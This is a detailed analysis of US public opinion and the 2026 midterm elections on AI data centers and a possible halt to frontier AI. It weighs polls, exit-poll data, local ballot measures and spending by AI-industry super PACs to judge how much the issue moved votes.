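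Many Republicans seem to support building AI data centers in the US but not in their own community. The New York Times and Siena University asked 1,503 likely voters in early September whether they supported building AI data centers "in the U.S.", according to TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026). Trump's 2024 voters split 49% in favor to 47% against, while Harris's voters were against by 75% to 18%. When UMass asked Republicans about data centers in their own community, they were against by 52% to 18%, and even the strongest supporters of Trump's movement were against by 42% to 25%.

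People mostly give local reasons. In the August survey, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% their utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. In the Times/Siena poll, 18% expressed distrust or dislike of AI. A company could meet most of these objections by building its own power plant, using less water and choosing a quieter site, and still train as many models.

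### Pausing or banning frontier AI

Support for a halt varies a lot with the question. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want proof first, and a good testing law might satisfy the second group. The result doesn't show how many would support stopping current training runs.

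In 2023, after the open letter that called for a six-month pause, YouGov found about 60% support for a pause on some kinds of AI development in several versions of its question. Rethink Priorities, a research group, then asked with more neutral wording and added the option of neither supporting nor opposing a pause. It found 51% in favor, about twice the 25% opposed. But a bare majority in a poll is a weak basis for a law that the industry would strongly oppose.

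Polls on data centers show more support for limits than for stopping construction. In the Times/Siena poll, 56% of voters favored limits on AI data centers, but only 38% supported a total ban on new ones. In December, Navigator gave voters an argument for building more data centers, followed by one of two replies. The reply that the country should build them in a way that protects consumers and makes technology companies pay their share beat the argument by 44 points. The reply that the country should slow or stop construction beat it by only 4.

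The test compares regulating and halting imperfectly, because the second reply also complained about tech billionaires getting richer, which may have put off some Republicans. Voters had also heard little about data centers at the time. But that one complaint is unlikely to explain a 40-point gap. Boudreau later found that most people want a slowdown *or* a halt, a finding that again combines the two answers that Navigator had found to be so far apart.

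Poll questions about a halt also tend to leave out the objections about China and delayed medicines, which voters would hear daily in a campaign. Supporters of a halt would point to the break-ins by AI agents. It's hard to say which side would gain more, and existing polls mostly measure opinion before people have heard these arguments.

### Whom voters trust

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI at the end of 2025. In Navigator's December survey, 25% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 23% trusted Democrats more. YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues poll results*, from about the same time, showed Republicans ahead, 20% to 18%. Most people either thought the parties were about the same or weren't sure.

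Democrats moved ahead during 2026 and led by 32% to 23% in Navigator's autumn poll. Republicans had lost only two points since December, so most of the Democrats' gain presumably came from people who had trusted neither party. But 45% still chose neither party. Pew Research Center (2026), which interviewed 3,554 adults in July, found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

In YouGov's results, Democrats led by 41% to 23% on the environment and by 42% to 27% on health care, both issues the party has plainly claimed. Their nine-point lead on AI, in a poll by the party's own allies, is about half their lead on the environment.

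In the Times/Siena poll from early September, by contrast, 42% of likely voters trusted Republicans more on data centers and 40% trusted Democrats more, according to TechRadar. Respondents opposed construction by 61% to 34%, yet quite a few trusted the party more in favor of building. The low number of undecided answers suggests that voters with no view on data centers chose the party they usually support. Van der Brug describes this problem with questions about competence, and it's a reason not to make much of a two-point lead for either side.

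Voters have clearer opinions about Trump's handling of AI. In the UMass poll, 57% said he had handled it poorly, up seven points since March, and 23% said he had handled it well. Democrats could benefit from this even if they don't gain voters' trust on AI. But they would lose this advantage when Trump leaves office, and he will not be on the ballot in 2028.

### How much the issue matters

Navigator Research asks voters to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on most (*Navigator Update 12.18.2025*, 2025). The share picking AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 16% by September 2026 and 21% later that autumn, though Boudreau notes that AI was still far below the cost of living.

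Very few people choose AI when they can name only one issue. In Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines 5.14.26* (2026), 1% of voters in competitive districts chose it. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1% called it the country's biggest issue and 3% the second biggest. Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue, but still ranked only 29th out of 39.

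AI had not risen far among voters' priorities by the election. The Blaze, citing Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology-industry group that leans Democratic, reports that AI and data centers ranked 19th in a Times/Siena list. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research center that opposes most AI regulation, reports that less than 1% of the electorate in an October Times/Siena poll called AI the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup ranking it came 10th of 11, ahead of only climate change. Kovacevich and Cato both have reasons to play down the issue, but the pollsters they cite don't, and Navigator's and Echelon's figures are just as low.

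Climate change also shows that a party can own an issue and gain little from it. Voters have seen Democrats as the party of the environment for decades, but few people choose their candidate on that basis, and Congress has passed major climate laws only rarely. Democrats could likewise win the public's trust on AI and still have no strong electoral reason to do anything as costly as a halt to AI development.

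### What the exit poll shows

The main evidence that AI moved votes in November is NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. These voters, 56% of the total, backed Democrats over Republicans by 65% to 33%.

The difference between 56% and "less than 1%" comes mostly from the question. In the exit poll, voters rated each issue separately, so they could call as many of them major as they liked. About nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living, according to CBS News (2026). Cato says that AI came last among the issues in several of NBC's exit polls. (NBC's and CBS's figures probably don't confirm each other, because NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*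 (2026) describes a single survey that the polling firm SSRS carried out for several news outlets.)

We can work out how everyone else voted. Let D be the Democrats' share of the national House vote, in percent. The voters who thought AI important were 56% of the electorate and gave Democrats 65% of their votes, so they contributed 0.56 × 65 = 36.4 points to D. The remaining 44% of voters must have contributed the rest, which makes the Democratic share among them

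(D − 0.56 × 65) / 0.44.

Democrats won about 56% of the vote and Republicans 42%, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). Democrats won by 32 points among people who said AI mattered to their vote. Subtracting those votes from the totals implies that Democrats lost by 9 points, about 44.5% to 53.5%, among the 44% of voters who said it didn't.

That looks as though AI won Democrats the election. But here is the same result as a table, for every 100 voters:

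| | Voted Democratic | Voted Republican | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called AI and data centers crucial or major | 36.4 | 18.5 | 1.1 | 56 |
| Did not | 19.6 | 23.5 | 0.9 | 44 |
| Total | 56 | 42 | 2 | 100 |

We could get exactly this table even if AI changed nobody's vote. Suppose 56 of the 100 people would have voted Democratic and 42 Republican regardless of AI, and that 36.4 of the Democrats (65%) and 18.5 of the Republicans (44%) told a pollster the issue was important. This only requires Democrats to be more likely to name the issue, and there are good reasons to expect that. They're more worried about AI, they like data centers less, and Trump had told his own supporters that AI fears were a hoax. Loyal Democrats who are angry at Trump may also be inclined to call every complaint on the list important.

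The table would look the same if AI had mattered a great deal. Suppose 3 of the 56 Democratic voters would have voted Republican if not for data centers. Without the issue, the result would have been 53 to 45, so it would account for 6 points of the 14-point margin. The exit poll can't show whether this happened, because it records how people voted, not how they would have voted otherwise. To find out, pollsters would need to interview the same people before and after they started to care about the issue.

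State results suggest that many people were expressing a general mood. Cato reports that 55% of voters in Ohio called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, against 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Data centers were central to Ohio's Senate race and the subject of around 20 local votes there, but the state's share was close to the national figure. If the campaign had made people vote on the issue, one would expect a higher share in Ohio.

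The August survey tried to address this problem by controlling for party, ideology and demographics. Among people who opposed data centers, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The survey found that opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after those controls. This is better evidence than the raw exit poll because it compares people who are similar in these ways. But some people may have already turned against Trump over prices or the war with Iran, and then come to dislike data centers because he promoted them. The survey report describes Republicans' ties to the industry only as something that "may have contributed" to the result.

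Toscano and Stone came closest to running an experiment. They told each respondent about one position held by either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district, chosen at random, and asked whether it made them more or less likely to support that candidate. Trump and Harris voters both became more favorable to candidates who wanted to hold AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were fairly neutral about preemption, but those in Michigan and Louisiana turned strongly against candidates who supported it.

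Because people were randomly assigned, the difference in their answers comes from the position itself. But what people tell a pollster about a single fact is a poor guide to how they vote after months of advertising about everything else, and Toscano and Stone advise treating the result with caution. It still counts somewhat against the idea that the issue naturally belongs to Democrats, because a Republican who takes on AI companies seems to benefit among Republicans. However, the result applies to liability, and they didn't test a candidate who wanted to stop AI development.

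### The local votes on data centers

The local ballot measures are a different kind of evidence, since people were voting on the thing itself. Almost all went against the industry, but the totals vary from report to report:

- National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) gives the same 40 out of 41 as Gage, after officials had finished counting.
- Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* has 45 measures, from a tracking site on the morning after, when five places had not yet reported.
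- Alaska Native News' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* has 43 wins out of 44.
- Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 47 for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union.
- Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives Ballotpedia's figure of at least 50 for the whole year, of which 47 had been decided and 46 favored more limits.

Ballotpedia's total is higher mainly because it includes votes from earlier in 2026. The other totals probably differ over what counts as a data-center measure. For example, one Kansas measure restricted a type of battery storage, and the one in Harwood, North Dakota, covered large industrial projects. The best figure for November 3 is 40 out of 41, since it came after the count was finished. The exception was Harwood, where voters rejected only a requirement to hold public hearings before approving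 large industrial projects.

About 77% of the votes cast were for restrictions on data centers, according to Slade and colleagues, and more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). In Upper Sandusky, Ohio, organizers were 20 valid signatures short hours before the filing deadline. They collected more, qualified with 17 to spare, and won with more than 76% of the vote. An activist group estimates that the industry and its allies outspent the local campaigns by about 100 to 1.

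The data center measures are weak evidence that Americans want to halt frontier AI. Slade and colleagues counted 265,967 votes in all, roughly a quarter of one percent of the more than 100 million people who voted in each of the last two midterms. The voters were also not typical. A town usually votes on data centers because a company wants to build one there or because residents fear that one will, and around half of these votes took place in a single state.

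Most of the measures were modest. National Law Review describes many as "targeted rather than categorical", commonly with a 25-megawatt cap on a site's power demand or a 180-day pause. Some went much further. Voters in Granville, Ohio, banned all data centers from the village, and one Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A 25-megawatt cap would keep out the giant data centers that train frontier models, but also many buildings that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

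The votes did not cover what companies may do with their computers elsewhere. The firm's lawyers advise developers that demand remains strong and that sites which already have power and permits may become more valuable. A resident of Sunbury, Ohio, where voters blocked a $2 billion Amazon project, could consistently be happy for Amazon to build it in Texas, while a voter who fears superintelligence would have reason to object to it there too.

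### Did AI decide any races?

Democrats did well nearly everywhere, which makes it harder to show that AI won any particular race. Their lead in the national House vote had reached 14.2 points by early December, according to Political Wire's *Democrats’ National Lead Keeps Growing* (2026). NPR calls it the biggest win for either party in 50 years. *Wave Of Blue* (Jenkins, 2026) reports figures from CNN analyst Harry Enten showing that all 50 states moved towards Democrats compared with the 2024 presidential result, by an average of about 14 points. That includes states where nobody campaigned about data centers.

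The result had plenty of other causes. CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump, driven largely by the economy, with most voters also opposed to his tariffs, his immigration enforcement and the war with Iran. His approval rating was 38% in early exit polls. Democratic leaders didn't say they had won on AI. Katherine Clark, who was in line to be House majority leader, said "We campaigned as affordability Democrats", and that this was every candidate's message.

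Data centers can be part of that message, because people blame them for higher electricity bills. Lori Lodes, who heads the environmental group Climate Power, told reporters that the issue "really defined affordability" for people. If she is right, data centers helped Democrats as a cost-of-living issue, and voters who switched to them for that reason have no particular interest in superintelligence.

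New Jersey's 2nd congressional district may be the strongest example of a race decided by data centers, based on the account in The New Republic's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026). Jeff Van Drew, the Republican incumbent, had backed a large data center there. One of its developers called his support "critical", and its investors gave to his campaign. Hundreds of residents came to council meetings, and Van Drew later withdrew his public support, but his opponent still attacked him for it. Van Drew won by 17 points in 2024 and lost by 3 in 2026.

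Trump won the district by 15 points in 2024, so a 3-point Democratic win is an 18-point swing from the presidential result. Enten's average was 14 points, but he calculated it when the Democrats' national lead was around 12 points, and that lead has since grown. Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points in 2024, so a 14.2-point Democratic lead is a swing of nearly 16. That leaves perhaps two points specific to the district, where House Democrats' campaign arm also spent $1.5 million late in the race. Districts often differ from the national swing by more than that. The national swing made Van Drew's race close, and data centers could then have made the difference.

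In Ohio, Democrat Sherrod Brown made data centers central to his campaign and beat Republican Jon Husted. In a memo that year, the National Republican Senatorial Committee had warned that the issue was an "anchor" dragging Husted down. The committee works to elect Republicans, so its warning is stronger evidence than the victory speeches of environmental groups. It shows that professionals in Husted's own party thought the issue was hurting him, although its warning was a prediction and didn't measure the damage.

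In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate, both turned against data centers as the backlash grew, and both lost. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott, called his pause on permits a pause "in name only". Voters may not have believed his late change of position. They may also have been voting on other issues, in which case it could not have saved him.

The number of winners doesn't show whether supporting a moratorium helped candidates either. Slade and colleagues found that at least 47 successful candidates for Congress and six for governor had campaigned for a federal moratorium. Seventeen of the congressional winners took a seat from a Republican. Slade and colleagues don't say how many supporters of a moratorium lost, so their success rate can't be compared with that of other Democrats. Democrats flipped nearly 50 House seats in all, and a wave that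 large elects candidates with all kinds of opinions.

Kovacevich claims the opposite, that Democrats running for governor who didn't support a data-center ban did better than those who did. His comparison has a similar flaw, because the candidates who backed a moratorium include Hinojosa in Texas and Amy Acton in Ohio, which are much harder states for a Democrat than California. A fair test would compare how far each candidate ran ahead of what a Democrat would normally get in that state in a similar year.

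Republican voters' behavior suggests a limit on how many votes the issue can change. Most Republicans told the exit pollsters that they opposed a new data center in their area, but they still mostly voted Republican, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). If the less than 1% of voters who called AI their top issue had all switched from Republican to Democrat, the national margin would have changed by less than 2 points. The effect could be larger, since people can also switch over an issue that isn't their top concern. But it would take a lot of them to explain a 14-point win, and hardly any of them had heard a candidate propose to stop frontier AI.

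## Which party's donors could accept a halt

In 2026, hardly any voters heard a candidate propose to halt frontier AI, and one likely reason is who pays for campaigns. Most of the biggest donors in AI politics build frontier models or invest in companies that do, and their largest gifts helped Republicans. Democrats have more donors who would lose nothing from a halt, but those donors mostly paid for attacks on politicians friendly to the industry.

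### Who paid, and what they wanted

Andreessen and Horowitz's network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 to campaign for a single federal AI law that would override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it another $25 million, according to Gage. One of its super PACs, Think Big, supports Democrats, and another, American Mission, supports Republicans. Its early supporters also came from both parties. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, lists Ron Conway, an investor who supported Harris in 2024, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, who gave $1 million to Musk's super PAC.

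The same donors were much less balanced in the rest of their giving. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle and the Brockmans gave $50 million, in each case mainly to Republicans. Both totals presumably include what they gave to Leading the Future.

Musk, whose company xAI trains frontier models, outspent everyone else. He put more than $445 million into the election, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, and Miller and colleagues say about $224 million supported Republicans in Texas. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit that focuses on Republicans and shares the White House's preference for fewer AI rules, pledged another $100 million for the midterms, according to The Nation (2026).

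Leading the Future copied the structure of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, which spent $166 million. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) found that crypto corporations had given $82.6 million to Fairshake and $56.2 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Fairshake supports candidates of both parties, but MAGA Inc. doesn't.

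Public First is the main network backing stricter rules. Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, lead it, and it has a committee for each party. Anthropic's $40 million went to its nonprofit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the use of the money on elections. Amodei himself gave the network $1 million.

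Two smaller groups belong to the faction Gage calls AI Populists. Guardrails Alliance gets money from AI-industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Tomorrow Together raises money from Democratic donors, and one of its leaders, Rob Flaherty, worked on Harris's 2024 campaign. Neither group tries to elect allies in both parties. Guardrails Alliance says its goal is "to make AI money politically toxic".

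Molly White's newsletter, Citation Needed, breaks down the networks' spending by party. The table shows this spending in millions of dollars up to summer 2026. The Fairshake row comes from a slightly earlier copy of the newsletter's tracker.

| | Supporting Democrats | Opposing Democrats | Supporting Republicans | Opposing Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (July) | 7.2 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 0 |
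| Public First (July) | 15.6 | 0 | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| Fairshake (June) | 17.7 | 13.4 | 27.0 | 0 |

Leading the Future had spent more on Democratic candidates ($15.2 million, for and against) than on Republican ones ($9.3 million), and it had attacked no Republicans. That makes sense if its donors thought they could already rely on Trump and the Republican leadership but still had to win over or frighten Democrats.

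### Why the totals disagree

Gage's figures for AI-focused super PACs are $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the side that wants rules. NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future and more than $63 million for Public First. White's tracker lists $79 million for all AI super PACs. These figures measure different things, so they can all be right.

Gage uses independent expenditures, which is money that a group spends for or against a candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Groups report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, a program collects the filings every six hours and replaces old figures when a committee amends them. Gage's $44.4 million also covers the populist groups and Public First's allies.

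The $63 million is Public First's own figure, and it is larger than the FEC total for the whole pro-rules side, so Public First must be counting more than independent expenditures. For example, it transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a California state senator who was running for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Such a transfer appears in both committees' accounts, so adding up the accounts counts it twice.

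Leading the Future is a large example of this problem. By October 14 its lead committee had raised about $76 million and paid out $52.2 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). But $47 million of the $52.2 million went to other committees. The lead committee reported no independent expenditures, because the affiliated committees that received the money bought the advertisements.

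Reporting dates can also make the totals misleading. In July, the trackers showed that Public First's three super PACs had raised $9.2 million and spent $20.8 million. This is probably because committees must report large ad purchases within a day or two but report donations much later.

Some of the money does not appear in public donor records. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, though part of that was pledges, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its nonprofit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors and had about $50 million in hand at the end of August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites a finding by The Intercept that the network routed more than $30 million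 through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules.

Both pairs of figures still show that supporters of AI rules outspent opponents in campaigns about AI. The two sides together spent much less than Musk.

### Rewards, threats and advertisements

A super PAC may not give money to a candidate, but it can reward or threaten one by buying advertising. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that outside money can decide who can run, who wins a close race, and whether the winner later supports a bill the donors oppose. The center campaigns for stricter limits on money in politics, but the donors describe their aims in much the same way.

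Adam Kovacevich says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that Leading the Future and Public First are partly sending a signal to other politicians. They can expect Leading the Future to attack them if they push AI rules without consulting the industry, and Public First to help them if they lead on AI rules. One expensive campaign may influence hundreds of lawmakers who are never the subject of an ad.

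The ads funded by AI super PACs say little about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that Leading the Future's first ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analyses more than 300 online video campaigns. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while an ad in Texas called Gober a "MAGA warrior". The donors were paying for the candidates' gratitude and didn't need voters to agree with them about AI.

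A candidate elected this way has made no promise about AI, so donors can't be sure what policies the candidate will support. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, but he came to support state AI rules that its funders oppose. McAdams also won, and he says he wants federal guardrails.

The money is most useful for blocking bills because, as NDTV Profit points out, stopping or diluting a federal law is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Opponents of a halt could therefore block it with 41 senators.

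### The primary that Alex Bores lost

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly, wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI developers. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target in the Democratic primary for an open congressional seat in Manhattan. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) reports that he was far from the front-runner at the time and that the attack boosted his campaign. Bores said the industry's donors sounded "terrified" of him.

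Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million. According to Gage, one of Public First's allies is Dream NYC, which draws on employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

On June 23, 2026, Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Neither AI network had spent much on Lasher, but he had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told both AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them. He has promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores.

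The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but the winner, Lasher, also wants to regulate AI. Public First spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, and its candidate lost. It is impossible to say how much either side's money mattered. Rogelberg notes that Lasher was expected to win anyway, and Bloomberg's money would have made him hard to beat in Manhattan whatever the AI companies did.

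The primary probably matters more for its effect on the donors. Brockman had planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million, but he backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. They seem to have stopped a donation three times as large as the network's spending against Bores, even though they can't vote on his private donations. Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in mid-October and said he would not give again.

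Bores asked only for frontier safety rules. If a law of that kind provoked $8 million in attack ads, a candidate who campaigned for a halt in a close primary should probably expect more. Public First would have less reason to help that candidate, because most of its money comes from a company that trains frontier models.

### What the groups got in November

Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress, and 41 had won when NDTV Profit counted, with two races still undecided. Most of them were in safe seats, so these wins are weak evidence of its influence on voters. It had also tended to back likely winners in the March primaries. American Mission spent $747,550 supporting Gober in a race that was never close, according to Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us*.

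The network's largest spending in a competitive race was for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though the FEC records that Gage used show only $3.2 million. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. American Mission also supported the Republicans Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost.

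Ten of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, and the results divided sharply by party. The Democrats it helped included Wiener, who wrote the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Republicans Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer and Alex Mealer lost, though Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also a Republican, won. Public First had hoped to show Republicans that supporting AI rules would help them win, but so far it has little evidence of that.

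Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent mostly against candidates, and all ten people they targeted lost (11 if Jon Husted, whom both groups targeted, is counted twice). Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Republicans lost almost everywhere, so Gage warns that it is hard to tell how much the spending contributed.

The tenth is more interesting because the national swing against Republicans can't explain it. Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat who represents part of Los Angeles, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres, a progressive challenger, after Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against him and $300,000 for her. But Gomez was already vulnerable. In 2022 he beat another progressive by only a few points.

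Tomorrow Together also targeted Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. Newsweek had named two Republicans, Marshall and Husted, as possible allies for Hawley on data centers, and both will be gone from the Senate in January. Neither supported a halt, so their departure does little harm to that cause. But the groups most willing to punish politicians who side with the industry are also removing Republicans who might have joined a bipartisan bill.

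Crypto donors also did badly. The morning after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races where crypto and AI super PACs had spent money. Their side lost nine. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Leading the Future spent only about $10 million in the whole general election, so most of the $74.7 million was probably crypto money.

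### Was the money toxic or badly placed?

Some Democrats think candidates now lose votes by taking AI money. Bores called an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organizers from the advocacy group Make the Road Action, reports that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost, including six of the eight who got the most from its executives.

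That is higher than the defeat rate for Republican incumbents in general. Democrats flipped nearly 50 of roughly 220 Republican House seats, or under a quarter. However, donors tend to give most to members in danger, since safe members have less use for the money. Most of the network's money for Graham, for example, arrived in the final weeks, when her seat already looked shaky. Such candidates would probably lose more often even if voters had never heard of their donors.

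A better test is to compare candidates from both parties who got money from each network. Gage names 13 candidates the two networks supported in competitive or otherwise notable races. The table shows how many won.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gives the right result for 12 of the 13 candidates. Guessing that Public First's candidates would win and Leading the Future's would lose gives the right result for eight. The one Democrat in Leading the Future's row, Jared Moskowitz of Florida, had the industry-funded network's help in his primary and then beat Singer, whom the pro-safety network Public First had backed.

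The sample is only 13 hand-picked candidates, two of whom ran against each other. But the pattern fits the simpler explanation that the donors backed Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. So does MAGA Inc.'s record. Its post-election FEC report shows it spent $471 million in 2026 and had $3.5 million left, according to Daily Kos' *Busted! In Midterm Aftermath, Trump's MAGA SuperPAC Is Almost Broke* (2026). Many of its ads were about transgender people, not AI.

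The donors' behavior before the election is better evidence of toxicity. Sledge found that the AI networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought the networks had realized how much the public disliked AI. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Consultants who had wanted lawmakers to fear them would not give up close races without a good reason. But the networks may also have been saving for 2028, since Leading the Future ended the cycle with over $20 million.

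An industry label probably hurts a candidate where there is a data-center fight, because an opponent can explain it in a few words. Elsewhere, most voters don't know who paid for an ad that never mentions AI. White (2026) points out in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that these super PACs won every race their candidates were certain to win anyway, but the members elected in those races will still take the donors' calls.

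Even so, the results give lawmakers less reason to fear the industry. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters on this issue than of pro-AI spending. That makes it easier to vote for audits or electricity rules, but it helps supporters of a halt less, since polls don't yet show that voters would punish a member for opposing one.

### Advertising on data centers

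Candidates spend their own and their parties' money on messages they expect to work. By the end of August, Republicans and Democrats had spent about the same on ads that mentioned data centers, with over $22 million supporting Republicans and more than $21 million supporting Democrats, according to NPR's analysis of AdImpact's ad-tracking figures in *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Most of the ads made the same complaints about tax breaks and electricity bills.

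The even split is a little misleading because Republicans spent over half of their money in Georgia, which had about 30% of all the spending, or some $13.5 million. They therefore spent at least $11 million there and less than about $11 million in the rest of the country, where Democrats spent roughly $19 million. Democrats also ran 127 different ads to the Republicans' 67.

Democrats then widened their lead in spending. MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers*, which seems to use later AdImpact figures, attributes 73% of the estimated spending to Democrats and 26% to Republicans. Sherrod Brown alone had spent $2.4 million on ads against Husted.

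Republican candidates for governor have also attacked their opponents over data centers, according to AdImpact's *2026 ad messaging snapshot* (2026). In Wisconsin, Tom Tiffany called his opponent "Data center David Crowley". A Republican operative told NPR that the party was staying quiet nationally because its members disagreed. The operative said the most popular answer was to allow data centers that pay for their own energy.

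Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counts 136 races in which Democrats or their allies ran ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, at a cost of around $60 million. It found only two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its total includes ads that link a Republican to Musk or Jeff Bezos but contain little about AI.

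The group points out that campaigns usually test a message before spending millions on it, so the ads are good evidence that Democratic consultants found an attack that works. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption in Washington. Some ads warned about AI's dangers, and some called for pauses on data centers. This is a start for a party trying to claim AI risk, but the consultants were testing which messages would beat a Republican and had no reason to test support for a halt.

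### Democrats' own technology donors

Democrats still accept the industry's money. Citation Needed's tracker, which covers crypto donors as well as AI donors, lists $104,300 in direct contributions from industry-linked donors to support Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, and $89,050 for Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico. These sums are small for politicians of their rank, and $104,300 is too little to have bought Jeffries's view of superintelligence. Neither man needed the money to win his safe seat, so donors were probably hoping for access.

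The super PACs spent larger sums supporting Democrats. Leading the Future spent nearly $600,000 on Jimmy Panetta of California, who, after winning, stressed the need to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness". A Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary challenge from Nida Allam, a progressive. Foushee co-chairs the AI commission that House Democrats set up in December 2025 to develop policy with AI companies and others.

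Anthropic's allies can help Democrats and still make a halt less likely, as the Foushee race shows. Foushee promises federal transparency, accountability and technical standards, the policies Public First wants. Her challenger, Allam, belongs to the wing of the party that wrote the bill to ban superintelligence. Public First may have backed Foushee mainly because she works on AI policy and was likely to be useful, but in doing so it protected a supporter of rules from a challenger on the left.

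The Tech Oversight Project warned Democrats just before the election not to go back to "Silicon Valley fundraisers" and light regulation. Some donors clearly hope they will. After Conway left Leading the Future, he started an effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. The industry will also have more reason to work with Democrats now that they control both chambers and write the legislation it wants to influence.

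Republicans depend more heavily on the industry's money. Gizmodo's *Republicans turn to Elon Musk and AI super PACs for a bailout* reads the Republican Senate committee's memo about Husted as a hint that AI companies should spend more to repair their image and help the party. The memo warned about data centers, so this reading is an inference, but it is consistent with the party's other funding. A Republican who called for a halt would risk losing Musk, Andreessen and Horowitz as donors, and the party has few others as large to replace them.

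### Who could live with a halt

Leading the Future's donors could not accept a halt. Stopping frontier training would directly hurt OpenAI, which Brockman runs with Altman, and lower the value of the AI companies that Andreessen and Horowitz invest in. They also believe regulation helps China, and they spent $8 million to defeat the candidate who wrote a much weaker law.

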